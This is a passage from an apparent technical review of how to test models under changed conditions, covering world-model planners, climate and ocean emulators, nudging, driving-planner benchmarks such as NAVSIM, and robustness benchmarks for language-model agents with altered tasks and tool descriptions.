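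On the carmaker's wet road, a better controller could probably prevent some of the failures but not all of them. If a sign comes into view only 40 metres ahead, no controller can stop a car that needs 50. Suppose the controller stops in time in 95 of 100 simulated runs on the dry road and in 60 on the wet one. The carmaker trains a second controller on wet roads and gives it the same 100 starts, and it stops in time in 70. Training on wet roads has then recovered 10 of the 35 runs lost by moving from the dry road to the wet one. The other 25 may have been impossible, or the second controller may not be very good.

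Zhang and colleagues warn that their comparison models do not give a mathematical upper limit either, and the block-pushing results show why testers should be careful. The comparison models scored more than twice as high under the changed dynamics as the original model did under the unchanged ones. Turning every command by 90 degrees shouldn't make the task easier for a model that has learned the new rule, so the two training runs probably differed in some other way.

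One possible cause is that the original reward head underestimated high scores. Only 114 of its 90,300 validation frames scored 0.5 or more. But a version trained on a more balanced set of scores raised the result only from 0.27 to 0.31. Training several models under each set of dynamics would show how much of the gap comes from variation between training runs.

A tester also has to decide whether the model may learn during the test. The main purpose of *JEPA-TTT* was to let the predictor keep learning from camera images, without any scores, while the encoder and reward head stayed fixed. Over 500 episodes under the changed dynamics, the average best score rose from 0.27 to 0.68. The same training under unchanged dynamics barely changed the average (0.68 before and 0.69 after), so more practice alone doesn't explain the gain. The predictor was therefore the part that had failed, and the encoder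 and reward head still worked well enough to support much better plans.

Much of this gain came from keeping what the model had learned. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, the model scored 0.73 when it kept its updates between episodes and 0.29 when it discarded them. The score under the new dynamics therefore depends on the rules of the test, including whether the model may keep its updates.

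The increase in prediction error was a poor guide to the loss in planning score. After either change, the frozen model's prediction error was about 100 times as large on the cube task but less than twice as large on the jointed arm. Yet planning scores fell by similar proportions, 60% and 73% for the cube and 63% after each change to the arm. Testers who care about task performance should therefore measure it directly.

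These changes are also rather artificial. None alters mass or friction, few real robots would have all their commands rotated by 90 degrees, and each change has only one severity. They show that a world model can break down when the dynamics change, but they don't measure how quickly its performance would fall as a joint wears out.

Engineering simulations usually have parameters with a physical meaning, which makes it easier to grade the change. *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues, 2026) uses SIMSHIFT, a 2025 benchmark built from industrial simulations. SIMSHIFT tests surrogates, which are networks that approximate a slow physics solver. In one task, hot rolling, the inputs include the thickness of a metal plate, how much the rollers reduce it, and two temperature coefficients. The benchmark's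 outputs are fields of values, such as the stress or deformation at every point. Its test data come from parameter settings absent from the surrogate's training data.

Suppose the training plates were between 50 and 150 millimetres thick. A tester could run the solver at 160, 180 and 220 millimetres to get the right answers, then find the thickness at which the surrogate's error becomes unacceptable. Thicker plates might have stress patterns that are harder to predict, so a surrogate trained on them would be a useful comparison here too.

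Unlike the planner, these surrogates don't act on the system, so their mistakes don't affect the next input. Those mistakes may still be hard to correct without new labels. Zimmel and colleagues' method for adapting surrogates to unlabelled data from new settings improved results by up to 7%, a small gain compared with those in *JEPA-TTT*, although the tasks and measures are very different.

### Changing the outside conditions

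Sometimes the rule stays the same and the conditions acting on the system change. Six thousand years ago, seawater followed the same physical laws as it does now, but the Earth's orbit was slightly different, so sunlight had a different seasonal pattern. A model should be able to predict the effects of such a change if it has learned the dynamics, but it may fail if it has learned only what usually happens under familiar conditions.

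Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested this with ocean emulators, networks that imitate a slower physics-based simulation. They trained an emulator on about 290 years of monthly data from one such simulation, the climate model CESM2 run under pre-industrial conditions. The emulator predicts the next month's temperature and salinity from the current month's values and the sunlight, heat flow and wind stress at the surface. It then uses its own prediction to predict the following month.

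For the test, Subel and Zanna used surface conditions from a CESM2 simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. These conditions change the pattern of the inputs but keep nearly all the ocean values within the range of the pre-industrial simulation. In each region they examined, at most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values fell outside that range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of warming from carbon dioxide. They therefore call the mid-Holocene data "in-distribution". Under the definition given earlier, the data are close to the training data but out-of-distribution, because the seasonal cycle is weaker and peaks at a different time.

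To measure the change in average temperature, the researchers ran the emulator from the same starting states under each set of surface conditions and subtracted one result from the other. Any error common to both runs cancels out. They then compared this difference with the difference between the two CESM2 simulations.

However, CESM2 had calculated the heat flow at the surface using its own ocean, so the emulator's inputs already contained some information about the change it had to predict. To find out how much, Subel and Zanna built two baselines that take the surface conditions as input but have no evolving ocean state. One is a linear regression at each location, and the other is a network with the emulator's architecture. The table shows how closely each predicted pattern of change correlates with CESM2's.

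| Change from pre-industrial to mid-Holocene | Emulator | Network without ocean state | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal temperature range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Variability of temperature, upper 200 m worldwide | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Average temperature, upper 150 m of the Atlantic | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

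The first two rows are good evidence that the emulator has learned something about how the ocean evolves. The last two are much weaker evidence, because a network with no ocean state did about as well or better. The emulator also reproduced an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, with a correlation above 0.98, which is less impressive given that the linear regression reached 0.90.

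The emulator often predicted the right pattern of change but the wrong size. Its changes in the seasonal range of the Pacific had only 66% of the true amplitude. The researchers had also trained a second emulator on the mid-Holocene simulation, so they could check whether the network was able to represent that ocean. When each emulator ran in its own climate, the difference between them had a correlation of 0.99 with the true change and 103% of its amplitude. The network could therefore represent both climates, and the missing amplitude came from running an emulator in conditions it had not trained on.

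The emulator did worst on slow changes deep in the ocean. Between 200 and 1,000 metres, its map of the average temperature change had a correlation of 0.01 with the true one. Longer runs wouldn't help, because the response had settled after about 75 years and the runs lasted 150.

The ordinary test error could not be used to identify which versions of the emulator responded well to the other climate. Subel and Zanna saved copies during training and compared each copy's error in the climate it was trained on with its response to the other climate. Across four training runs, the rank correlation between the two ranged from about +0.7 to −0.5 in the Atlantic. In the two pre-industrial runs, further training eventually removed most of the emulator's ability to respond correctly, and the average correlation in the Pacific fell to 0.21 and 0.12.

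The researchers therefore report results from an earlier copy of the pre-industrial emulator, which they chose because they saw the decline in the mid-Holocene test. Someone with data only from the training climate would not have known to stop there, so an emulator chosen in the usual way, by its lowest error, might do considerably worse.

When conditions always change together, a model can't learn which one produced an effect. Over the past 80 years, the sea surface has warmed while carbon dioxide has risen. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, separated the two in SHiELD, a physics-based model of the atmosphere, and compared its results with those of several emulators.

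The mildest test gave the emulators the observed sea temperatures from 1979 onwards but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. In SHiELD, the air near the surface still warmed because the sea did. In an older emulator, trained on the historical period, it warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020. That emulator had wrongly linked much of the warming to carbon dioxide instead of the sea. It was still accurate on the historical data, because carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together there.

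The next test warmed the whole sea surface by 4°C and left carbon dioxide at historical levels, and the same emulator predicted that the land would cool. A third test suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide above a sea that could warm only gradually. In SHiELD, the upper atmosphere took about 60 days to cool and the lower atmosphere warmed slowly. A second older emulator, trained on climates that had already adjusted to their carbon dioxide levels, jumped almost at once towards the final state, completing the change in under 15 days in the upper atmosphere and about 90 days in the lower.

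Rainfall in that emulator decreased, as it did in SHiELD, but by about ten times as much. This was mostly due to a built-in correction that scales rainfall to keep the total amount of water consistent. The emulator had added far too much moisture to the air, and the correction reduced rainfall to compensate. A tester who checked only the direction of the change would have passed the emulator despite these errors.

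To solve the problem, Clark and colleagues ran nine more SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed by 1°C a year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days. They trained a new emulator on a mix of this data and the older kinds. In the 4°C test, its near-surface temperatures typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22°C, and it also closely matched SHiELD's response to the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The new emulator was trained on 90 years of data, fewer than the roughly 132 and 120 years used for the older ones.

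They also trained the same network without the new simulations, and it did worse in the harder tests. Like the comparison models in *JEPA-TTT*, this pair helps distinguish a limit of the network from a limit of its training data. The network could learn the separate effects, but the older data didn't contain the information it needed. The 4°C test is less demanding for the new emulator than for the old ones, though, because the new one was trained on sea surfaces up to about 5°C warmer at many carbon dioxide levels.

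Short runs can miss some failures. When Clark and colleagues ran the new emulator for 1,000 years in each of four steady climates, three runs remained stable. In the fourth, although the outside conditions had not changed, the water in the upper atmosphere almost vanished in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years.

A tester can also apply the same outside change at several strengths. In *CAMulator*, Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained an atmospheric emulator on sea temperatures from 1979 to 2010, then tested it with the sea warmed by 2°C and by 4°C. The emulator adjusted to the warmer sea, but its response appeared too weak at 4°C, and its high latitudes were too cold, especially in the northern winter. Chapman and colleagues think this is probably because the emulator has no land or sea ice that can respond to the warming. If so, more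 training on the same variables might not fix the problem.

### Nudging a second model towards the record

All these runs drift away from the reference record over time. In a chaotic system such as the weather, this happens even when the rules stay the same, because tiny differences grow. After a few weeks, a rerun may have a storm on a day when the record has sunshine. The tester can still compare averages over many years with the record, but no longer individual days.

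*Nudging* keeps the two together. The tester runs a second model, whose dynamics differ from those of the record, and continually pulls it towards the record:

dv/dt = f(v) − (v − u)/τ

Here u is the state in the record, v is the state of the second model, and f is the second model's own rule. The last term pulls v back towards u, and the pull is stronger when the gap between them is larger or the relaxation time τ is smaller.

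Take a single temperature that stays at 0 in the record, so u = 0. Let the second model's rule be f(v) = −(v − 2), which takes v to 2 if nothing interferes. The nudged temperature stops changing when

−(v − 2) − v/τ = 0, which gives v = 2τ/(1 + τ).

| Relaxation time τ | Temperature at which v settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 |

With τ = 0.1, the adapted data stay very close to the record but show little of the new dynamics. With τ = 10, they show most of the new dynamics but are far from the record. In a chaotic system, a large τ also lets the timing of the adapted data drift from that of the record, so the days no longer correspond. If the second model is fixed, τ could therefore control the severity of the shift.

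Stamatelopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DySCo* that a well-chosen τ lets fast changes follow the second model's own rule while slow changes follow the record. The best value depends on the problem, and they found by experiment that six hours worked best for theirs.

Nudging also damps the second model's natural fluctuations, because it pulls against every departure from the record, including those the model should have. In the example, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 1 without nudging and 1 + 1/τ with it. If random disturbances keep arriving, the variance of v falls to τ/(1 + τ) of its normal value, which is 9% for τ = 0.1, 50% for τ = 1 and 91% for τ = 10. A model tested on such data might look robust because the nudging had removed the extremes.

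Stamatelopoulos and colleagues call this artificial dissipation. To correct it, they rescale the nudged data to the mean and standard deviation of the second model when it runs freely, a step they adopt from *GEN²* (Wang, Barthel Sorensen and Sapsis, 2025). This restores the overall spread, but a tester would still need to check the extremes separately, since two datasets can have the same standard deviation and very different extremes.

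Both papers use nudged data mainly to train corrections, so using the data to test a model extends their method. Wang and colleagues train a network to correct the errors of a statistical climate emulator that takes little compute. They can't train it by comparing a free run of the emulator with the real record, because the weather on any given day differs between the two in ways the network can't learn to predict. Nudging keeps the emulator's weather close to the record, so they can pair the two day by day for training. They then apply the trained correction to free runs of the emulator.

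There is some evidence that corrections trained this way carry over to new conditions. Wang and colleagues trained their correction on a single simulation of the most severe of four emissions scenarios. When estimating the temperature that only 2.5% of values exceed, their method had an error below 0.5°C in all four scenarios, including the three it wasn't trained on. This result depends on the emulator as well as the correction, so it doesn't show how realistic the nudged data are on their own.

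One shortcut that works for training would cause problems in a test. Modifying a full climate model to include the pull is laborious, so Stamatelopoulos and colleagues nudge an emulator that needs less compute. They also calculate the emulator's own changes in advance, from a free run, instead of recalculating them from the nudged state. In the example above, a free run that has settled at 2 no longer changes, so its precalculated rate of change is 0. The pull would then take v to 0 whatever the value of τ, and the new dynamics would have no effect on where v settles. The researchers consider the shortcut accurate enough for producing training pairs, which they rescale afterwards. A tester who wants to see the effect of the new dynamics would need to calculate f(v) from the nudged state at each step.

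The expected answers also need care, because nudged data follow neither the old rule nor the new one exactly. With τ = 1, the example settles at v = 1, although under the second model's rule v should be rising at a rate of 1. A forecasting model that had learned this rule perfectly would predict a rise and be marked wrong against the nudged data. The tester can avoid this by using the nudged run only up to the start of each forecast, then switching off the pull and letting the second model run freely for the length of the forecast. The free run provides the correct answer and is too short to drift far from the record.

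## Generating new situations near recorded trajectories

A model's own small errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations even when the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the carmaker has recordings of a human driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The *planner*, the program that chooses the car's path, steers one degree too far to the right. After 50 metres the car is about 0.9 metres off centre, and the recordings contain no photographs from that position.

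An *open-loop* test, which gives the planner one recorded frame at a time, would miss this problem. Each frame puts the car back where the human driver had it, so errors never accumulate. A closed-loop test lets them accumulate, but a planner that uses cameras then needs new pictures after every small step. A compromise is to generate a limited number of situations near the recorded trajectory and run the planner from each one.

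### Moving the starting point

The simplest way to make a new situation is to change the starting state of a recorded trajectory. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues did this in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) for robots that learn a movement by copying demonstrations. They picked a demonstration at random, then took a random point from a sphere around its starting state as the new start. The sphere's radius was 10% of the starting state's distance from the origin, so a demonstration that starts at (3, 4), 5 units from the origin, would have a sphere of radius 0.5.

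They then ran each policy from the new start and compared its path with the demonstrated paths, giving more weight to demonstrations that began nearby. The table shows the mean squared error for a set of two-dimensional handwriting movements.

| Policy | Error from demonstrated starts | Error from new starts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.04 | 8.63 |
| Stable policy (SNDS) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
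| Stable policy (SDS-EF) | 0.03 | 1.78 |
| Contractive policy | 0.02 | 0.32 |

From the demonstrated starts, all four policies look nearly perfect. From the new ones, behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated motion and guarantees nothing elsewhere, sometimes never reaches the target. The stable policies always reach it but may take a very different route. The contractive policy, which was the researchers' own, guarantees that paths from any two starts come together exponentially:

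distance after time t ≤ α × exp(−γt) × distance at the start

With α and γ both equal to 1, a starting error of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.07 by t = 2.

This way of choosing starting points is partly arbitrary, because moving the origin of the coordinates changes the radius. It also works only where nearly any point in the sphere is a sensible one. For a car, a random point might be on the pavement or inside a parked van. The planner would also need camera pictures from the new position and a believable record of how the car got there.

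### Preparing driving situations in advance

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) address these problems in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, whose method underlies NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark for driving planners. The test has two stages. In the first, the planner receives a recorded frame, which includes the camera images, the car's speed and recent motion, and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. It plans a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator drives the car along that path without running the planner again. Other vehicles react to the car according to simple rules, while pedestrians move as they did in the recording. The simulation produces a score and an endpoint.

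In the second stage, the planner starts from several new positions and plans another four seconds from each. Cao and colleagues prepare these positions before they test any planner, so they arrange them in a grid centred on the human driver's position after four seconds. The points are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road. The grid is long enough to cover the distances the car could reach by braking or accelerating at 4 metres per second squared. A car that starts at 10 metres per second could stop after 12.5 metres or travel up to 72 metres in those four seconds, so its grid would have roughly 100 points.

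Each point then needs a heading and a motion history. If the car were moved a metre to the left without changing its recorded motion, that motion would no longer fit its position, and a planner that uses it might fail for that reason alone. The researchers therefore search a collection of human driving for the trajectory that best matches each point. They reject any candidate that differs from the original driver by more than 1 metre per second in speed, 1 metre per second squared in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading.

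They also remove any start at which the car would already be in a collision, off the road, on the wrong side or running a red light. They then discard any scene with fewer than five valid starts left. Removing off-road starts has little effect on the test, because a first-stage plan that takes the car off the road scores 0 anyway. On navhard, the benchmark's hard test set, 5,462 synthetic starts remain for 450 recorded frames, or about 12 per frame.

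Finally, the researchers render the camera pictures with *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in three-dimensional space. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from the recorded camera positions match the real photographs. It can then draw the scene from positions where no camera has been. Moving vehicles have their own blobs, so the program can put them in new places. Fitting one scene takes an hour or two, but the finished pictures can be reused for every planner tested later.

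### From driving scores to one number

Both stages use the same score for a four-second plan:

score = C × A × D × L × (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E) / 16

The four multipliers measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions (C), stays on the drivable area (A), drives in the right direction (D) and obeys traffic lights (L). Each is 1 if the car complies and 0 after a serious violation, and C and D can also be ½. The terms in brackets, each between 0 and 1, measure progress (P), safe time to collision (T), lane keeping (K), comfortable continuation of the car's recent motion (H) and consistency with the plan from the previous frame (E). A car that breaks no rules, makes 80% of the expected progress and fails only on consistency scores 13/16, or about 0.81.

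The expected answer is therefore any path that satisfies these rules, so the planner doesn't have to copy the human driver. The planner isn't penalised for breaking a rule that the human also broke in the recorded scene, perhaps to pass a parked lorry. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this exemption could hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes.

The second-stage scores are then averaged with weights that depend on how close each start is to the planner's own endpoint. The first plan doesn't affect which pictures the planner receives next, but it does affect how much each one counts. If a start is at distance d from the endpoint, its weight before scaling is

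exp( −d² / 2σ² )

where σ² is 0.1 square metres. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the endpoint lies between two neighbouring grid points, 0.2 metres from one and 0.3 metres from the other. The next closest grid point is 0.7 metres away.

| Distance from endpoint (m) | Weight before scaling | Final weight | Second-stage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
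| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.64, compared with 0.43 if all three counted equally. If the first-stage score is 0.95, the combined score is 0.95 × 0.64, or 0.61.

Suppose the nearest start is 2 metres away. Its weight before scaling is exp(−20), about two billionths, but dividing by the sum still makes the final weights add up to 1, so the result looks as precise as if the start had been 10 centimetres away. This can easily happen, because rows of starts are 5 metres apart along the road and an endpoint can be up to 2.5 metres from the nearest row.

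The result can also change abruptly. If the endpoint is 2.4 metres past one row and 2.6 metres short of the next, the nearer row gets over 99% of the weight. Moving the endpoint forward by 20 centimetres gives over 99% to the other row. According to *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's software counts all starts equally if the weights are so small that their sum is numerically zero. A tester could reveal these cases by reporting the distance to the nearest start alongside each score.

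The weights also ignore speed. All the prepared starts have speeds close to the human driver's, so if a planner brakes hard, the car in the follow-up situation may be moving faster than it would have been under the planner's own plan.

*FPD-Drive* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 450 recorded frames form 225 pairs, taken half a second apart. To get the final result, the benchmark's software multiplies the two stage scores for each frame, then averages over frames. If a planner scores 1 and then 0 in one scene, and 0 and then 1 in another, this gives 0, whereas averaging each stage first and then multiplying would give 0.25.

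Scores on the two stages can also move in opposite directions. In *VITAL* (2026), extra training raised a planner's first-stage score from 82.3 to 83.3 out of 100 but lowered its second-stage score from 47.1 to 46.2. A test on the recorded frames alone would have shown only the improvement.

### Agreement with a closed-loop simulator

Cao and colleagues checked pseudo-simulation by comparing its scores for 83 planners with those from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. They used 244 recorded frames and 4,164 synthetic starts. The correlation across planners was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the first stage alone. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, a common open-loop measure, had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores.

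Pseudo-simulation also calls the planner less often, about 13 times per scene (once for the recorded frame and once for each synthetic start), compared with 80 times in an eight-second closed-loop run. Its calls are independent, so they can all run at once. With only a quarter of the synthetic starts, the correlation was still above 0.85.

The improvement from 0.83 to 0.89 is fairly small for a comparison of this size. If the 83 planners were independent, a 95% interval around 0.89 would run from about 0.83 to 0.93. But they are variants of only five basic designs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers also chose the kernel's width and the rule for combining the stages partly because these gave high correlations, so 0.89 may be slightly too high. A high correlation across planners that range from very poor to very good also doesn't mean the test can rank two similar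 ones.

A more serious limit is that none of the 83 planners used camera pictures. They received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, because nuPlan can't test planners that rely on sensors. The correlation therefore supports the choice of starts and weights but isn't evidence about the rendered pictures. NuPlan is also a simulator, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict how a planner would perform in a real car. The other vehicles follow simple rules in both tests, so agreement between the tests can't show that the traffic is realistic.

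### How much of the drop comes from the pictures

To check the rendering separately, the researchers used LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real photographs. They tested it on the real photographs from the recorded frames, on rendered versions of the same frames, and on the synthetic starts. The perception score in the table measures how well LTF's map of the road and vehicles overlaps with the true map.

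| Pictures | Perception score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, new starts | 36.9 | 44.2 |

The middle row is a control, like running an image editor without requesting a change. Rendering alone lowered LTF's driving score by only 1.3 points, even though it made LTF noticeably worse at recognising its surroundings. Moving to the new starts lowered the score by another 16.8 points while barely changing LTF's perception. This is good evidence that faults in the pictures did not cause most of LTF's drop, although a planner that relies more on fine visual detail could react differently.

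The second stage is also harder in ways that would affect any planner, so LTF's lower score there doesn't necessarily mean that it recovers badly from small errors. Chen and colleagues point out that the allowance for breaking rules the human driver also broke applies only to the recorded frames. The lane-keeping rule is also hard to meet from some of the synthetic starts. A car fails it by staying more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its route for two seconds, so a car that starts 2 metres off centre has to move 1.5 metres sideways in that time. LTF's lane-keeping score falls from 94.2 on the recorded frames to 45.4 on the synthetic starts. Since lane keeping has 2/16 of the weight, this fall could explain at most about 6 of the lost points.

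PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, stays on the drivable area in 98.8% of first-stage plans and 90.6% of second-stage plans. Rendering can't have caused that drop, because PDM-Closed receives exact positions and a map instead of pictures. LTF's figure falls by a similar amount, from 79.5% to 70.2%, so a good part of its loss on this measure may come from the difficulty of the starts.

### Results for current planners

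Scores on navhard are still well below those on navtest, the benchmark's ordinary set of recorded scenes. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged but added a program that rescores its candidate paths and another that keeps successive plans consistent. The combined system scored 51.8 on navhard, compared with 41.2 for Drive-JEPA alone, and 90.2 on navtest.

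That gap overstates the effect of the new starts, because Navhard also contains more difficult scenes, such as unprotected turns in dense traffic, and its score is the product of two stage scores. A planner that scored 90 in both stages of every scene would get 81.

In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 57.9, which they describe as a new state of the art. They trained a planner called DrivoR to locate traffic lights and signs as well as to drive, and added simulated scenes to its training data. Without retraining DrivoR, Chen and colleagues raised its score from 54.6 to 56.7 by adding a check that each new plan continues smoothly from the previous one.

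| Planner | Navhard score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its current speed and direction | 11.4 | Cao and colleagues |
| LTF | 25.1 | Cao and colleagues |
| Drive-JEPA | 41.2 | Jain and colleagues |
| Code WAM | 50.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Drive-JEPA with rescoring and plan memory | 51.8 | Jain and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed | 56.6 | Cao and colleagues |
| DrivoR with a continuity check | 56.7 | Chen and colleagues |
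| DrivoR with simulated scenes and traffic signs | 57.9 | Zhang and colleagues |

The best camera-based planners have thus caught up with PDM-Closed, which doesn't have to recognise anything. But the last three scores are too close to rank with confidence. Jain and colleagues tested a rule that rejects paths contradicting stated facts about the scene. It beat a control by 2.0 points, but the 95% interval for that margin included zero. The control changed the same frames without using the facts, so this comparison was better controlled than one between planners from different papers.

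Scores from different papers may come from different versions of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues mark several results as older than an official bug fix, including a score of 45.5 for a planner called ZTRS. On the March 2026 leaderboard that Cao and colleagues reproduce, ZTRS has 48.1, with nearly identical component scores. LTF has 25.1 in two of the papers and 23.1 in *Code WAM*, with the same component scores. A difference of two or three points may therefore come from the scoring software.

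The test can also become less informative when planners train on similar scenes. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces training scenes in much the same way as Cao and colleagues produce test scenes, using Gaussian splatting and the same spacing of 0.5 metres sideways and 5 metres along the road. Adding these scenes to the training data raised planners' scores by up to 8.6 points on navhard and up to 2.9 on navtest. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adding them raised DrivoR's score from 48.3 to 54.6.

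The training scenes come from different recordings, and navtest uses only real pictures, so the planners must have learned something useful beyond the look of rendered scenes. However, some of the larger gain on navhard may come from practice with the same offsets and rendering faults. A tester could check this by using different software to render a few starts that the training recipe doesn't cover, such as a car 3 metres off centre where the road is wide enough.

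## Changing the tasks and tools of language-model agents

A language-model agent also follows a trajectory, because each of its actions affects what it reads next. It receives a request, then calls tools such as a database search and reads the results until it treats the task as finished. Almost everything it receives is text, so a tester can easily alter part of a task by editing that text. It is harder to make sure the altered task is still possible and to work out what now counts as success.

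Suppose the carmaker has an agent that manages bookings at its garages, and a customer asks it to move her service to Tuesday. This reference task has five parts:

| Part | In the reference task | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer asks to move her service to Tuesday | She forgets to name the day |
| Procedures | The agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking | An outdated rule stands beside the current one |
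| Carried-over context | She gave her registration number in an earlier conversation | The number is missing |
| Tools | One tool finds bookings and another changes them, each with a written description | The description wrongly says that the search covers only this month |
| Success check | The database holds one booking for her, on Tuesday | The agent must also have asked which day she wanted |

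The success check should change only when another change alters what counts as correct. An agent cannot guess the day if the task omits it, so that version is fair only if a simulated customer can supply the day when the agent asks.

The check usually examines the final state, not the steps the agent took to reach it. After a travel task, for example, *ReliabilityBench* checks the reservation's status and the passenger's name. Two wordings of a task form a matched pair if they should lead to equivalent final states, even if the agent calls different tools.

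### What the agent reads and how the environment responds

Changing the instruction, the procedures or the context alters what the agent reads, but not how the database works. If the search tool starts to time out or returns last week's bookings, the dynamics change, because the environment responds differently to the same action.

Some edits to tools are harder to classify. In one test in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads that an argument is called "reservationId" instead of "reservation_id", and the software translates the name back before running the call, so the call still works. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent reads about a tool called "search-code", but the server accepts only "search_code", so a call that follows the description fails. The server hasn't changed, but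 the agent couldn't tell this from a server that had changed without an update to its documentation.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, changed the dynamics more directly. Their agents move around a small grid, collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" setting can change how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another square, and every 100 steps, the agent's actions can become less reliable or use more energy.

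On the largest grid, the five models won between 0% and 38% of their 50 games. These games combined all the changes with noisy observations and hidden rules, so the results don't show which change hurt performance. The models that won any games on that grid took between 42 and 85 steps on average to do so, so many wins probably came before the change at step 100. The researchers also varied one factor at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, so a single game moves the success rate by 20 percentage points.

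### Altering one part of a task at a time

Xu and colleagues isolate the changes better by altering only one part of a task. They adapted tasks from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon's tasks use several software applications. Each edit targets one of four parts: the instruction, the procedures, the carried-over context or the tool descriptions. It removes something the task needs, adds something irrelevant, or makes something incorrect, which gives 12 combinations. In a coding task, for example, the procedures might omit a required approval, include an obsolete review process beside the current one, or tell the agent to merge code before testing it.

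They produced the altered tasks in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the original task and picks a part that can change without altering the goal.
2. A language model makes the edit, guided by examples. It may misspell a name or misdescribe a tool, but it must not change an amount, a date or a verdict.
3. If information is missing, the researchers add a scoring rule that requires the agent to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplies it. All other edits keep the original success check.
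4. A separate language model checks that only one part has changed, that the goal is the same, that success is still possible, and that the task runs. If a candidate fails any check, the process starts again with a new edit.

The tasks in APEX-Agents have no earlier conversation, so the editing model first invents one and then alters it. If the original task is run without a conversation, it differs from the altered version by more than the intended edit. A tester using this method should also run the task with the invented conversation unaltered, just as a tester using an image editor should include a run with no change requested.

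Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each benchmark. Each model ran every original task and each of its 12 altered versions once, and all runs used the same agent software. The table shows some of the scores and the **relative degradation**, which is the fall in score divided by the original score. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while each Toolathlon task either succeeds or fails.

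| Model | APEX-Agents: original → altered | Relative degradation | Toolathlon: original → altered | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
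| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks, and their original scores poorly predicted the size of the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents and lost nearly half of it. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

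The figures for single models on Toolathlon are rough. With 25 tasks, GLM-5.2's original score of 16% means four successes. One more success would have raised its relative degradation from 56% to about 65%, and one fewer would have lowered it to about 41%. (GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.0% does not correspond to a whole number of successes in 25 tasks, so its average may include extra runs.)

The most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues compared the edits using the five models that had a score for every combination of target and type of edit. On APEX-Agents, changing the procedures did more damage than changing any of the other three targets, and irrelevant additions did more damage than either of the other two types of edit. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's instruction did much more damage than any other combination.

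In one of their examples, a missing detail leads to a wrong answer. The task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times its earnings, it pays 4.5 times the target's earnings, and the target earns $466 million. The right answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The edit removed the 17.1 from the notes given to the agent. The figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open, and the agent could also have asked for it. It did neither and reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition.

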